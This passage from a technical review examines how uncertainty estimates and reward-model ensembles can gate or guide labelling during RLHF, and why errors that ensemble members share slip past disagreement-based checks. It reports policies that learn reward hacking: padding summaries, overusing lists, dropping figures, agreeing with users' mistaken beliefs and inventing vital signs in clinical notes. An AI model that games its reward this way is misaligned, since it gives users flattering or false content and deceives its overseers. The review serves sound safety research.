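| 2.0% | 68.7% | 68.5% | 632 s | 625 s |
| 10.7% | 71.6% | 70.0% | 1,113 s | 1,093 s |
| 26.7% | 76.6% | 73.5% | 2,200 s | 1,979 s |
| 44.1% | 81.9% | 77.1% | 3,007 s | 2,615 s |
| 100% | 88.1% | 88.1% | 5,642 s | 5,642 s |

Sending a random 44.1% of the comparisons to the judge achieves 45% of the possible gain, while choosing the same share by uncertainty achieves 69%. On RewardBench, where the reward model alone scores 87.3% and the judge scores 92.3%, sending the most uncertain 42.5% to the judge achieves 86% of the gain.

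Uncertain comparisons also take the judge longer, so the advantage per second is smaller than the advantage per call. On RewardBench, sending the judge the most uncertain 24.1% of comparisons took 540 seconds and gave 90.6% accuracy, while sending a random 42.5% took 541 seconds and gave 89.1%. On RewardBench's chat questions, the reward model and judge together scored up to 98.3%, higher than the reward model alone (95.8%) or the judge alone (95.5%).

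The benefit for language models trained with this system was small. On Arena-Hard, a test of open-ended requests, the win rate was 28.1% without the judge, 29.8% when 18.3% of comparisons were sent to the judge based on uncertainty, and 28.5% when 17.5% were sent at random. Sending 6.4% at random gave 26.5%, less than with no judge, so differences of a point or two may be noise.

### Letting the same model think again

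Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CAMEL*, do without a second model. Their judge, with 14 billion parameters, first names the better of two responses in a single token. Its confidence is the gap between the log-probabilities of the two possible verdicts:

c = |log P(A) − log P(B)|

If c is below 5 (a probability of 99.3%), the model writes a short reflection and then gives a final verdict. To teach it to revise its initial verdict, Zhu and colleagues trained it on every comparison twice, once with each possible initial verdict forced, and rewarded only the final verdict.

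| | RewardBench | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never reflect | 90.5% | 74.8% | 65.2% | 76.8% |
| Reflect if c < 5 | 92.4% | 81.9% | 69.1% | 81.1% |
| Always reflect | 92.8% | 84.2% | 71.6% | 82.9% |

The gate keeps about 70% of the average benefit of reflection. It loses the rest on wrong, high-confidence verdicts that reflection would have corrected. The confidence c is a single network's output probability, so it can be high even on unfamiliar inputs. Zhu and colleagues show that accuracy rises with c on their three training datasets, but this is weaker evidence about responses from a policy whose training rewards exploiting the judge's mistakes.

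### Returning the labels to the reward model

Neither system breaks the loop. Xu and colleagues use DeepSeek-R1's verdicts to train the language model but not the reward model, so a kind of response that was unfamiliar to the reward model at the start of training is still unfamiliar at the end. They describe training the reward model on the verdicts as a natural extension.

Singhal, Huang and Fayek (2026) take that step in *AERO*. For each prompt, the policy writes 20 responses, and each member of an ensemble votes for the one it scores highest. The disagreement is the entropy of the votes. With ten members, it is 0 if all choose the same response, 0.50 if they split eight to two, and 0.69 if they split evenly between two responses.

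In each batch, a method from image processing finds the threshold that best separates high-disagreement prompts from low-disagreement ones. The high-disagreement prompts go to an expensive judge, the oracle. For each of the others, the ensemble labels the pair of responses it is most confident about. The policy trains on both kinds of label, but the ensemble trains only on the oracle's because learning from its own labels would gradually corrupt it.

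With two language models of 1 and 1.5 billion parameters, AERO reached higher win rates than three rival methods at the same number of oracle labels, up to about 30,000. Its lead over the closest rival, SEA, was small but consistent. SEA also uses an ensemble to explore but does not choose prompts this way. The oracle was a reward model that was also used to determine the win rates. AERO is still vulnerable to errors shared by all ensemble members, because when their vote is unanimous, it trains the policy on their label without querying the oracle.

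### A learner that may answer "I don't know"

*Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) formally defines this way of learning. At each step, the learner receives an input and either predicts the output or answers "I don't know" and then sees the output. With high probability, every prediction must be within ε of the truth, and the learner can answer "I don't know" only a limited number of times.

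They illustrate this need with an agent that walks to a goal by one of three routes, which cost 12, 13 and 14. The agent knows the features of every stretch of road but learns a stretch's cost only by walking it. It tries the route that costs 13 first and fits a rule to the costs it has seen. A natural choice of rule predicts a cost of 14 for both other routes, so the agent takes the first route forever and never collects the data that would correct its estimate. A confident guess causes this loop, and a gate can cause the same one.

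An agent can find the best path if it works out which costs its data determine. The costs it has seen determine the cost of the 14-point route exactly, because the features of that route's new stretches are combinations of features the agent has already observed. The cost of one kind of stretch on the 12-point route remains undetermined. The agent provisionally assumes that those stretches have zero cost, tries the route and finds the best path on its second attempt.

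The simplest learner of this type is an ideal ensemble. It keeps every hypothesis that fits the data so far, predicts when they all agree and asks when any two differ. Each answer rules out at least one hypothesis, so the number of questions is always less than the number of hypotheses it starts with. Li, Littman and Walsh give the example of a bar where one patron starts fights and another prevents them. Ten patrons make 90 possible pairs of troublemaker and peacemaker, so the learner needs at most 89 questions to be able to predict the outcome for all 1,024 possible groups.

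The guarantee holds only if one of the hypotheses is true, and none of the five straight lines is. Suppose the state at x = 10, with its true reward of 1, is added to ten correct labels evenly spaced from x = 0.1 to x = 1. The best-fitting line through the origin then has a slope of about 0.13. It is nearly right at x = 10 but predicts 0.13 at x = 1, where the true reward is 0.8. More labels cannot remove this error, because no straight line through the origin fits both rewards.

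Declining to guess can also require many questions. Suppose a rule is true only if certain of 40 yes-or-no conditions all hold. A learner that may guess "false" when unsure makes at most 41 mistakes, but one that must never be wrong may need on the order of a million questions. Noisy answers increase the number needed. Estimating the probability of a single yes-or-no outcome to within 0.1, with 95% confidence, takes up to 185 questions by Li, Littman and Walsh's bound.

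### Choosing what to show a person

Christiano and colleagues used disagreement among three reward predictors to choose which pairs of clips people would compare. For every pair they showed, they drew ten candidate pairs, used each predictor to predict the better clip, and chose the pairs whose predictions had the highest variance. *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023) gives this variance as p(1 − p), where p is the fraction of models that rate the first clip higher. With three models, the variance is either 0, when they all agree, or 0.22, when they split two to one.

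They compared this choice with random queries, using simulated labels, and it made performance worse in some tasks. They call the method a crude approximation and suggest choosing queries by the expected value of the information instead.

The variance of the votes can mislead because it ignores how confident each model is. If one model gives the first clip a 51% chance of winning and another gives it 49%, the votes are split and the variance is at its maximum of 0.25. The variance is the same if the models give 99% and 1%. *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* also considers expected information gain, which is the entropy measure of epistemic uncertainty applied to a question. The expected gain from the answer is only 0.0003 bits in the first case but 0.92 bits in the second.

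Even with a better measure of uncertainty, a learner can pick poor questions. *Reliable prediction*, an entry in a wiki on AI alignment, warns that a learner that seeks out ambiguous cases may ask people "weird" questions instead of informative ones. One remedy is to draw questions only from a realistic source.

Asking for help at random can also work as well as asking selectively. In *Selective Progress-Aware Querying for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, Muraleedharan and Anamika (2025) had a simulated robot arm request help when its learning stalled. It learned to pick up a cube every time, compared with 61% of the time without help, and used 13.2% of its question budget. Asking at random also gave 100% success and used 12.6% of the budget. Muraleedharan and Anamika attribute this to the simplicity of the task, where help was useful at almost any moment.

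Choosing questions carefully saves little when labels are cheap. In Christiano and colleagues' experiments, contractors answered a typical question in three to five seconds. At the US minimum wage, the roughly 5,000 labels for an Atari game cost about $36, compared with $25 for computing. The choice of questions matters more when each answer requires a specialist.

### When a driving agent should ask for help

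A person can also help by taking control. In robot-gated imitation learning, the agent acts by itself and decides when to hand over to a human, whose actions it then learns to copy. The usual method is to train several policies and request help when the variance of their actions exceeds a fixed threshold. This variance measures uncertainty about which action to take rather than how good a state is, but the rule has the same form as a confidence threshold on a reward model.

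In *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism*, Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025) compared such a rule with a human supervisor's decisions in a driving simulator. In one recording, the car in front turned sharply and the human judged that help was needed, but the uncertainty estimate did not flag the danger. In another, the rule called for help on a curve that the agent had already learned to take safely. The two recordings illustrate both kinds of mistake but don't measure how often either occurs.

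Their replacement, AIM, learns a score Q for how likely a human would be to step in. Training pushes the score towards −1 for the human's action in a recorded state, and towards +1 for the agent's action if the two differ by more than a set amount. A second training term passes the scores back to earlier states, so that the agent can ask for help before the mistake happens. The agent asks when Q exceeds a threshold, which the algorithm keeps updating, and takes over again once its action is close to the human's. As the agent improves, fewer of its actions count as deviations and it asks for help less often.

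Cai and colleagues report that AIM improves on Thrifty-DAgger, an uncertainty-based method, by 40% in both human takeover cost and learning efficiency. AIM still uses a threshold, but applies it to a score learned from differences between the agent's actions and a human's. These differences can reveal a mistake that variance across several policies misses because the policies all make it. Learning the score requires some human corrections at the start, and the score can be wrong in states unlike those the human has shown. A designer could adapt this idea to a reward model by training a second network to predict where the model's scores differ from people's labels.

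### Paying the agent to explore

If no judge can assess a state until the agent reaches it, the designer can give the agent an incentive to go there. In *R-MAX* (Brafman and Tennenholtz, 2002), the agent initially assumes that every action in every state earns the highest possible reward, and it follows the best plan under that assumption. The plan either earns a high reward or leads to something unknown, in which case the agent corrects its estimates from what it observes. MOReL does the opposite and gives anything unknown the lowest possible reward.

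Suppose a familiar room gives 0.6 points per visit on average, and an unfamiliar one gives 0 or 1 with unknown probability. By the bound above, the agent can learn the unfamiliar room's average to within 0.1 in 185 visits. If that average is 0.2, exploring causes a one-time loss of 185 × 0.4 = 74 points. If it is 0.9, an agent that avoids the room loses 0.3 points per visit for as long as it runs, and its total loss exceeds 74 points after 247 visits. An optimistic agent therefore does better over a long run, as long as a bad visit does no harm beyond the lost points.

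*Reward Uncertainty for Exploration in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) applies the idea to a learned reward. Its method, RUNE, adds a bonus to the reward that grows with the disagreement among an ensemble of reward models. When the models disagree strongly about a behaviour, human feedback on it would be new, so trying it should lead to more informative comparisons. In the experiments, an agent learned manipulation skills from a scripted teacher instead of a person.

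Unlike in R-MAX, a visit under RUNE does not by itself reveal the true reward, because the teacher still has to compare the agent's behaviour with something else. Without new labels, the bonus makes matters worse. In the five-line example, a bonus equal to the spread would raise the reward at x = 10 from 8 to 8.8, although the true reward is 1.

*PRISM*, by Abdollahi, Ashrafi and colleagues (2026), improves chip designs written as code and uses optimism to choose which candidates to measure. A language model proposes rewrites, and a quick simulation discards those that fail to compile or that behave differently from the original. Five reward models then score the survivors. PRISM ranks them by the mean of the five scores plus half their variance, minus a penalty for near-duplicates. The top ten go to a commercial synthesis tool, which determines their area, power and delay. Because PRISM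 keeps a design only if its measured results justify it, an overrated design wastes just one run of the tool.

On a standard set of small circuits, PRISM reduced area by 24%, power by 25% and delay by 21% on average. It isn't clear how much the uncertainty bonus contributed, because Abdollahi and colleagues did not test the system with only that bonus removed. The full system scored 0.98 on their utility scale, compared with 0.72 when it chose randomly among the designs that passed the simulation and 0.92 without the penalty for near-duplicates.

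Optimism about uncertain predictions is safe when errors have minor consequences and the true value is measured before anything depends on the prediction. Chip synthesis and video games whose score is the true objective meet both conditions. Driving a car on a public road doesn't meet the first, and training a language model against a fixed reward model doesn't meet the second, because a bonus for uncertainty directly reinforces overrated responses and nobody checks them.

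The designer can also use optimistic reward estimates to choose which cases people label and pessimistic ones to reward the agent. In the five-line example, a person would inspect x = 10, while the agent would receive a fallback reward there. This breaks the loop only if the uncertain cases come from a source that doesn't depend on the agent's reward, such as a simulator or a separate policy that explores.

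### Labelling where optimisation could lead

All these methods except the one that detects stalled learning depend on an estimate of the model's uncertainty. In *How to post-train on a surrogate*, Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026) instead choose what to label based on how training might change the policy. They start with a cheap judge and a small budget of expert labels. The designer picks some outputs, has an expert label them, and corrects the judge before training the language model.

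They treat training as multiplying each output's probability by exp(βr), where r is the corrected judge's score and β measures how strongly training optimises it. They prove that the trained model falls short of the ideal one by at most

(β/2) · C · Var(h − r)

where h is the expert's score, Var(h − r) is the variance of the remaining error over the outputs sampled for labelling, and C measures how badly that sample covers the outputs that training might favour. If training could make an output 30% likely and the sample contains it 0.1% of the time, C is at least 300.

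To keep C small, Dandapanthula and colleagues consider every reward function within a set distance of the judge. For each output, they take the highest probability that training on any of these functions could give it. They then rescale these numbers to add up to one and draw the outputs to label from the result, which they call the envelope. It has a simple formula. If s is the output's probability after training on the uncorrected judge and σ is the largest error they allow for on that output, its weight before rescaling is

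s / [s + (1 − s) exp(−βσ)]

With βσ = 3, an output with s = 1% gets a weight of 17%, while one with s = 50% gets 95%. So the envelope favours what the flawed judge would produce and gives its rarer outputs an extra boost. In practice, one can train a model on the flawed judge, sample from it and keep each output with a probability that depends on s.

Their toy example has one good output with a true reward of 0 and K bad ones with a true reward of −1. The judge scores the good output 0 and each bad one γ > 0. The untrained model produces a bad output with probability ε. If ε is 1% and γ is 1, the judge's average error on ordinary samples is only 0.02, yet training with β = 10 makes 99.6% of outputs bad. Labeling an output corrects the judge on that output only.

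For K = 100, the theorem implies that about 1,540 labels drawn from the envelope are enough to correct every bad output with 95% probability. Even with 7,100 labels drawn from the untrained model, at least 96% of the trained model's outputs remain bad, also with 95% probability. If every judge in an ensemble assigned γ to the bad outputs, the judges would not disagree, so selecting outputs to label by uncertainty could not have targeted the bad ones.

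In one experiment, a language model answered trivia questions with two possible answers each, after a user had stated a wrong belief. The judge rewarded agreement with the user, and training on the uncorrected judge raised the model's error rate from 3.1% to 37.7%. With 256 labels on ordinary samples, the error rate was still above 33%, because 97% of those samples were correct answers. With 256 labels on samples from the envelope, half of which were wrong answers, it fell to 2.1%. Labelling all 116 answers took about 450 draws from the envelope, compared with more than 14,000 from the untrained model.

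In a second experiment, closer to practice, a small language model wrote clinical notes from conversations between doctors and patients, and a judge scored them for completeness. The judge's instructions rewarded recorded vital signs, so the judge overrated notes with invented vital signs. Another language model rewrote the instructions after seeing just eight notes labelled by GPT-5.6 Terra, which stood in for a physician.

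| | Notes with three or more invented vital signs | Quality, from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.6% | 0.651 |
| Trained, eight ordinary notes labelled | 19.8% | 0.563 |
| Trained, eight envelope notes labelled | 1.0% | 0.658 |

The two trained models differed in quality by 0.095, with a 95% interval from 0.049 to 0.150. Over three training runs, the envelope prevented the harm but barely improved on the untrained model.

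The method assumes that both the expert's scores and the corrected judge's lie within the chosen distance of the original judge's. Dandapanthula and colleagues acknowledge that this usually cannot be verified. The method is also better at finding overrated outputs than underrated ones. The formula can multiply an output's probability by at most exp(βσ), about 20 when βσ = 3, so an excellent output that the judge rates far too low will still almost never reach the expert.

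## Does disagreement show when a reward model is wrong?

Gates, smooth discounts and most rules for requesting labels assume that ensemble members disagree where they are wrong. To see when this holds, split each member's prediction for an input s into three terms:

rₖ(s) = r*(s) + b(s) + eₖ(s)

Here r*(s) is the true reward, b(s) is the shared error, which all members make alike, and eₖ(s) is the individual error of member k, which averages out to zero over many possible members. The ensemble's mean is r* + b + ē, where ē is the average of the individual errors. The standard deviation starts by subtracting this mean from each prediction, and both r* and b cancel:

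rₖ − r̂ = eₖ − ē

Disagreement therefore depends only on the individual errors. Suppose the true reward is −1, the shared error is +3 and the individual errors have a standard deviation of 0.1. All members predict about 2 and their disagreement is about 0.1, so a gate with a threshold of 0.5 accepts a prediction that is 3 points too high.

An ensemble whose members share more of their mistakes also looks more confident. Suppose each member's error has a variance of 1 across inputs, and a fraction ρ of that variance is shared. On average,

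squared disagreement = 1 − ρ

squared error of the mean = ρ + (1 − ρ)/K

When five ensemble members share no error (ρ = 0), their typical disagreement is 1 and the typical error of their mean is 0.45. When ρ = 0.9, the disagreement falls to 0.32 and the error of the mean rises to 0.96, even though each member is as accurate as before.

Disagreement can still be useful, because a gate only needs it to be higher where the error is larger. The error that the models share and the differences between them may both grow as inputs become less familiar. In the example of the five straight lines, the shared error beyond x = 1.25 grows by 0.8 for each unit of x and the spread grows by 0.08. A threshold of 0.1 stopped the agent in the right place even though the spread and the shared error came from different mistakes. It takes experiments to find out whether real reward models behave like this.

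### A weak correlation

Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, measured how closely disagreement within an ensemble follows its error. They used comparisons of summaries and language models of 117 million to 1.3 billion parameters, which are small by today's standards. Because human choices are noisy, they first trained one reward model, the oracle, on all the human data and treated its probabilities as the truth. They then trained ensembles on labels drawn from the oracle and calculated the error of each prediction as the KL divergence between the ensemble's probabilities and the oracle's.

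The rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.25 with three members and at most 0.36 with 42, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. A correlation of 0.36 explains about 13% of the variation. If the two quantities follow a joint normal distribution after rescaling, a gate that rejects the 15% of predictions with the most disagreement would catch about 26% of the worst 15% of errors with three members and about 31% with 42, compared with 15% for random rejection.

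Gleave and Irving also used disagreement to choose which comparisons to label. Their program repeatedly drew 16 comparisons and picked the most informative one, selecting up to 4,096 in total. Over five runs, no selection rule did significantly better than choosing at random. The ensemble's average probabilities were well calibrated, meaning predictions of 80% came true about 80% of the time. But calibration concerns total uncertainty, much of which was noise in people's choices.

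Gleave and Irving suspected that the ensemble members were too similar. Each member began as a copy of the same pretrained language model, with only the final layer replaced by random weights. Fine-tuning needs few labels because it stays close to the pretrained model, but this also keeps the members alike. Training each member on a different half of the data made no significant difference. They suggested pretraining several language models instead, and speculated that an ensemble of thousands might also be enough.

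Enlarging the ensemble to thousands of members would probably help little. If the members' scores are normally distributed, the variance estimated from K members has a relative error of √(2/(K − 1)), which is 100% for three members and 22% for 42. Most of the noise is gone with 42 members, so a larger ensemble would mainly give a more precise measurement of the spread, which is only weakly related to error.

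The experiment may understate how useful disagreement is during reinforcement learning, because it used ordinary summaries rather than the output of an optimised policy, where both errors and disagreement can be much larger. It also measured disagreement between probabilities, which hides differences between raw scores when the probabilities are close to 0 or 1. However, the experiment could not detect mistakes that the ensemble shared with the oracle, because it counted them as correct.

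### Twenty-five reward models per task

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues tested the effect of pretraining in *Helping or Herding?*, which appeared in 2023 and at a conference in 2024. They pretrained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters). The five models of each size differed only in their random seed, which determined the starting weights and the sample of pretraining text. They fine-tuned each model five times for each of three tasks, giving 25 reward models per task and size. The tasks were judging summaries of Reddit posts, judging replies from a helpful assistant, and judging whether a summary was factually consistent with its source.

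The 25 models were about equally accurate on familiar data. At the largest size, they picked the better Reddit summary 71.4% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points between models. Across all tasks and sizes, the standard deviation ranged from 0.3 to 1.2 points.

The reward models differed more when they were used to choose between outputs. Eisenstein and colleagues sampled several responses, took the one that scored highest under one reward model, and scored it with the others. Models from other pretraining runs gave it much lower scores than models from the same run did, and this gap remained at larger model sizes. When two models from different pretraining runs scored the same 16 Reddit summaries or assistant replies, their highest-scoring responses differed more than half the time.

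Whether an error is shared depends on the ensemble. Models fine-tuned from the same pretraining run share the errors that run introduced, but these errors are individual when each model has its own run. Suppose that, on some response, every possible model has an error of +2, pretraining adds an error with a standard deviation of 1, and fine-tuning adds one with a standard deviation of 0.3. Five models fine-tuned from the same run disagree by about 0.3, while five from separate runs disagree by √(1² + 0.3²), or about 1.04. A gate with a threshold of 0.5 accepts the prediction in the first case and rejects it in the second.

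Separate pretraining made ensembles better. With ensembles of five of the largest reward models, best-of-n sampling for Reddit summaries beat the starting policy 90% of the time if the models came from separate pretraining runs, and 87.3% of the time if they differed only in fine-tuning. Single models averaged 85.3%. In reinforcement learning, overoptimisation was most common with single models and still frequent with ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning. With separately pretrained members, it occurred only for the smallest reward models.

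These results are based on scores from a larger T5 reward model. It was trained on the same human preferences as the other reward models, so it could share their mistakes. When Eisenstein and colleagues instead used PaLM 2, a language model not trained on those preferences, as the judge, they found more overoptimisation.

Penalising disagreement added little beyond averaging the scores. Eisenstein and colleagues compared the mean of the five scores with the median, the minimum and the mean minus one standard deviation. The mean was usually the best or close to it, and the minimum was generally worse. The more cautious rules did slightly better only for smaller models on Reddit summaries. Most of the benefit therefore seems to have come from averaging out individual errors. These results are less encouraging for a gate than the earlier ones from Coste and colleagues, who used simulated rather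 than human labels.

### Mistakes that fooled the whole ensemble

Even separately pretrained ensembles did not prevent five kinds of reward hacking, in which the policy exploits a flaw in the reward model. The share of assistant replies formatted as lists rose to roughly half during training, compared with about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected replies in the human data. Reddit summaries doubled in length, and so did their overlap with the original post. In the factual consistency task, summaries became shorter and left out numbers.

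People had preferred slightly longer summaries of Reddit posts. The reward models learned this preference, and the policy then wrote summaries far longer than was typical in the data. The five straight lines made the same kind of mistake. In the factual consistency task, the policy could earn reward even more easily by writing short summaries without figures, which contain little that could be wrong. Ensembles helped only slightly in that task, and separate pretraining made little difference.

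Eisenstein and colleagues conclude that all members agreed these changes were improvements. Their evidence is somewhat indirect, since it comes mostly from how policies behaved when trained on each member and on the ensemble's mean. Lists reached about half of the outputs for only three of the five members. The other two may have scored some lists lower, in which case a gate could have rejected those lists. But with every member, summaries of Reddit posts grew longer and factual summaries lost their numbers, so a gate would probably have missed those problems.

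### Why more members do not help

Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, prove what happens as an ensemble grows. They treat each reward model as a random draw from the models a training procedure could produce, and write r̄ for the average of all of them, which is r* + b in the notation above.

When a policy is trained as well as possible on the mean of n reward models, with a fixed KL penalty, the true reward it earns approaches that of a policy trained on r̄ as n increases. The expected gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. If r̄ equals the true reward, the policy approaches the best result the KL penalty allows, but if the models share an error, it approaches the result that error produces.

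The proof first compares policies trained on any two reward functions r and s. Their true rewards differ by at most

C · SD(r*) · √E[(r − s)²]

where the standard deviation and the expectation are taken over outputs of the untrained policy. If r is the mean of n models and s is r̄, the square root shrinks like the error of any average of n independent draws.

In the example with a shared error of +3, the mean prediction is too high by 3 ± 0.045 with five members and by 3 ± 0.0045 with 500. The disagreement between members stays at about 0.1, so adding members will not make the gate reject the prediction.

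Stronger optimisation makes a shared error exponentially more harmful. If the reward model overrates an output by N points, training multiplies that output's weight by exp(N/λ), where λ is the strength of the KL penalty, on top of the weight it would get from a correct reward. For N = 3, weakening the penalty from λ = 1 to λ = 0.5 raises this factor from 20 to 403.

A designer cannot use the theorem to choose the number of ensemble members, because the constant C can be as large as about 5 billion for rewards between −1 and 1 and λ = 0.1. Monteiro Paes and colleagues also ran no experiments with ensembles, so the support for their explanation of shared mistakes comes from earlier work such as that of Eisenstein and colleagues.

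### What makes members differ

Designers can make members differ at several stages, and the later they do it, the more the members have in common.

| Members of the ensemble | What they have in common |
|---|---|
| Small heads on one frozen language model | Everything the language model represents or fails to represent |
| Heads on a trunk that trains with them, as in FRESH | The trunk, including what it learns from the feedback |
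| Adapters or full copies fine-tuned from one model | The starting weights and the pretraining text |
| Models from separate pretraining runs | The architecture and the source of the text |
| Models from different developers | Much of the public text on the internet |

In each case, the members usually also learn from the same human judgements. Heads on a frozen model share the most and need the least compute. *RewardUQ*, the comparison of uncertainty methods for language reward models, penalises each such head for moving away from its own random starting weights, to preserve some variety among them.

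Comparing reward models built on different developers' base models reveals differences that changing the seed may not. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) compared ten leading reward models built on either Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama. Each model scored every token in its vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" A Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to variations of "Love", while a Llama-based reward model from the same developer, trained on the same preferences, favoured "Freedom".

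Christian and colleagues used 54 versions of the question. Half were positive, like this one, and half were negative, such as asking for the worst thing ever. For the positive versions, Llama-based models ranked words about individual achievement relatively high, while Gemma-based models did the same for words about relationships. The pattern reversed for the negative versions. They found the same difference in the probabilities of the underlying language models, before any training to predict rewards. It also persisted when they trained their own reward models with identical data and settings.

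An ensemble built only on Gemma would therefore tend to agree about "Love", and adding a Llama-based member would show that this agreement depends on the starting model. Neither answer is wrong, so the disagreement does not indicate an error. A gate that rejected predictions whenever the members disagreed would discard differences in values along with mistakes.

Some shared errors come from the labels. Gleave and Irving describe an earlier project that collected 60,000 comparisons of summaries and trained a model that simply copied the opening sentences of the source text. Its developers thought the labellers, who were short of time, had preferred copied text because it was easy to check for accuracy. Separately pretrained reward models would all learn that preference from these labels. Disagreement between the models could reveal it only if at least one of them learned from people who had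 more time or different instructions.

### Confident but wrong

A gate's designer mainly needs to know how often the accepted predictions are wrong. *RewardUQ*, published by Yang, Stante and colleagues in February 2026, includes a measure close to this, called the confident false rate. Each response gets an interval, its predicted reward plus or minus a multiple of the uncertainty, and a comparison counts as confident if the two responses' intervals do not overlap. The confident false rate is the share of all comparisons that are confident but rank the wrong response higher.

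Two of the paper's worked examples, each with 110 comparisons, illustrate how this rate relates to a gate:

| | Example A | Example B |
|---|---|---|
| Confident and right | 40 | 70 |
| Unconfident and right | 60 | 30 |
| Confident and wrong | 2 | 5 |
| Unconfident and wrong | 8 | 5 |
| Share of accepted predictions that are wrong | 4.8% | 6.7% |
| Ranking score | 0.33 | 0.52 |

Without a gate, 9.1% of the predictions in each example would be wrong. Yang and colleagues compare methods by the ranking score, which rises with confident correct predictions and falls with confident mistakes. The score is higher for example B, although a gate would let through more than twice as many mistakes there. A high score therefore doesn't guarantee that few of the accepted predictions are wrong.

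Yang and colleagues compared four methods: an ensemble of 20 small heads, an ensemble of eight adapters, dropout with 20 random masks, and a single linear head that estimates its own uncertainty. They used language models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, but tested the adapters and dropout only up to 4 billion. No method was always best. The starting model mattered most, especially for methods that keep it frozen. These did much better when the starting model had already been trained on about 26 million comparisons to judge responses.

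The ranking scores improved less and less as the models grew, which Yang and colleagues attribute to overconfidence in larger models. The confident false rate fell with size, but more slowly than the rate of confident correct predictions rose. With a larger model, a smaller share of the predictions a gate accepts should therefore be wrong on a fixed test. But a larger share of the model's remaining mistakes probably have high confidence, and a gate cannot remove those. Yang and colleagues deliberately left out reinforcement learning, so their results do not show how the confident false rate changes once training pushes a policy toward confident mistakes.

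### What a policy does with the remaining mistakes

Disagreement between reward models rises, on average, during optimisation, which is the best argument for using it. Eisenstein and colleagues measured this on summaries of Reddit posts. Every 2,000 training steps, they sampled five summaries of each test post and compared how pairs of reward models ranked them. The rankings became less similar as training went on, especially with a weak KL penalty and between models from separate pretraining runs. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) uses the standard deviation across several reward models to detect unfamiliar responses, and notes that similar methods have worked in control tasks, computer vision and language processing.

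Disagreement therefore detects some errors, and a gate can remove those. But the share detected on a fixed test overstates the protection, because the policy can learn to produce outputs whose errors go undetected. Suppose an untrained policy produces good outputs 98% of the time. The reward model correctly scores these at 0 but scores all bad outputs at 3. The ensemble's members disagree about 90% of the bad outputs, and the gate replaces those scores with 0. Training then multiplies each output's probability by exp(reward/λ).

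| | Before training | No gate, λ = 0.5 | Gate, λ = 0.5 | Gate, λ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 98% | 10.8% | 54.3% | 0.3% |
| Bad, members disagree | 1.8% | 80.3% | 1.0% | under 0.1% |
| Bad, members agree | 0.2% | 8.9% | 44.7% | 99.7% |

At λ = 0.5, the gate reduces the share of bad outputs from 89% to 46%. But it catches only about 2% of the bad outputs the trained policy produces, compared with 90% of those produced before training. At λ = 0.25, nearly all outputs are bad despite the gate. Average disagreement would still look reassuringly low, because the members agree on almost all the outputs the policy produces.

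### Measuring distance instead

Eisenstein and colleagues point out that ensembles don't directly measure how far an input lies from the training data, and they recommend methods that do. These methods can flag an error that all the models share, because they don't rely on disagreement between models. Having one network predict its own uncertainty isn't sufficient, because on an unfamiliar input that prediction is also an extrapolation and may be as unreliable as the reward. This limitation applies to the range that Pan and colleagues derive for each score from predicted quantiles.

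The single linear head in *RewardUQ* does measure a kind of distance. The language model turns each response into a list of numbers z, and the head's uncertainty is

u = √(zᵀH⁻¹z)  with  H = λI + Σ (z⁺ − z⁻)(z⁺ − z⁻)ᵀ

Here z⁺ and z⁻ belong to the preferred and rejected responses in a training comparison, I is the identity matrix, and λ is a constant unrelated to the KL penalty. Suppose z has two features, λ is 1, and the responses in each of 99 comparisons differ by 1 in the first feature and not at all in the second. H then has 100 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere.

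| Response | Uncertainty |
|---|---|
| 1 unit of the first feature | 0.1 |
| 10 units of the first feature | 1 |
| 1 unit of the second feature | 1 |

The head is uncertain about features that the comparisons never tested and about extreme amounts of features that they did test. A policy produces extreme amounts when it makes summaries longer and longer. This method had the highest ranking score in most of Yang and colleagues' settings, though the ensemble of small heads beat it on one of the three training datasets. The method works only if the language model gives unusual responses unusual values of z. Xu and colleagues' fast reward model uses a similar formula and adds spectral normalization to make this more likely.

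Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, change the reward model so that distance becomes more informative. They train its internal representation S to maximise

I(S; Y) − β · I(X; S | Y)

where X is the text, Y is the human choice and I is mutual information, a measure of how much one variable reveals about another. The first term rewards the representation for predicting people's choices, and the second penalises it for keeping other details of the text. The aim is to discard spurious features such as length.

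They then sample responses from the starting policy and calculate the mean μ and covariance matrix Σ of their representations. The distance of a new response s is

D = √[(s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ)]

This is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures a shift in each direction in units of that direction's standard deviation. A shift of 2 counts as 4 where the standard deviation is 0.5, and as 0.5 where it is 4. Miao and colleagues had GPT-4 identify reward hacking in the outputs of trained policies. Across four language models and 15 datasets, the responses it flagged were much further from the starting policy's responses than the others were.

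A designer can use distance as a penalty or a threshold. To set the threshold, Miao and colleagues assume that the representations follow a normal distribution, which gives the probability of each distance. They flag a response if the starting policy would produce one that far away less than, say, 1% of the time. If the share of flagged responses climbs during training, the designer can stop early.

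During training, they subtracted the distance from the reward. The table gives the results for Llama 2 7B. GPT-4 judged which policy's response was better. The remaining comparisons were ties.

| Opponent of the policy trained with the distance penalty | Helpfulness: won, lost | Harmlessness: won, lost |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble, mean | 50.9%, 13.6% | 57.2%, 10.5% |
| Ensemble, minimum | 45.5%, 16.7% | 51.3%, 14.9% |
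| Ensemble, variance penalty | 50.3%, 15.9% | 56.5%, 10.8% |
| Same reward model, no distance penalty | 28.2%, 24.2% | 39.2%, 16.3% |

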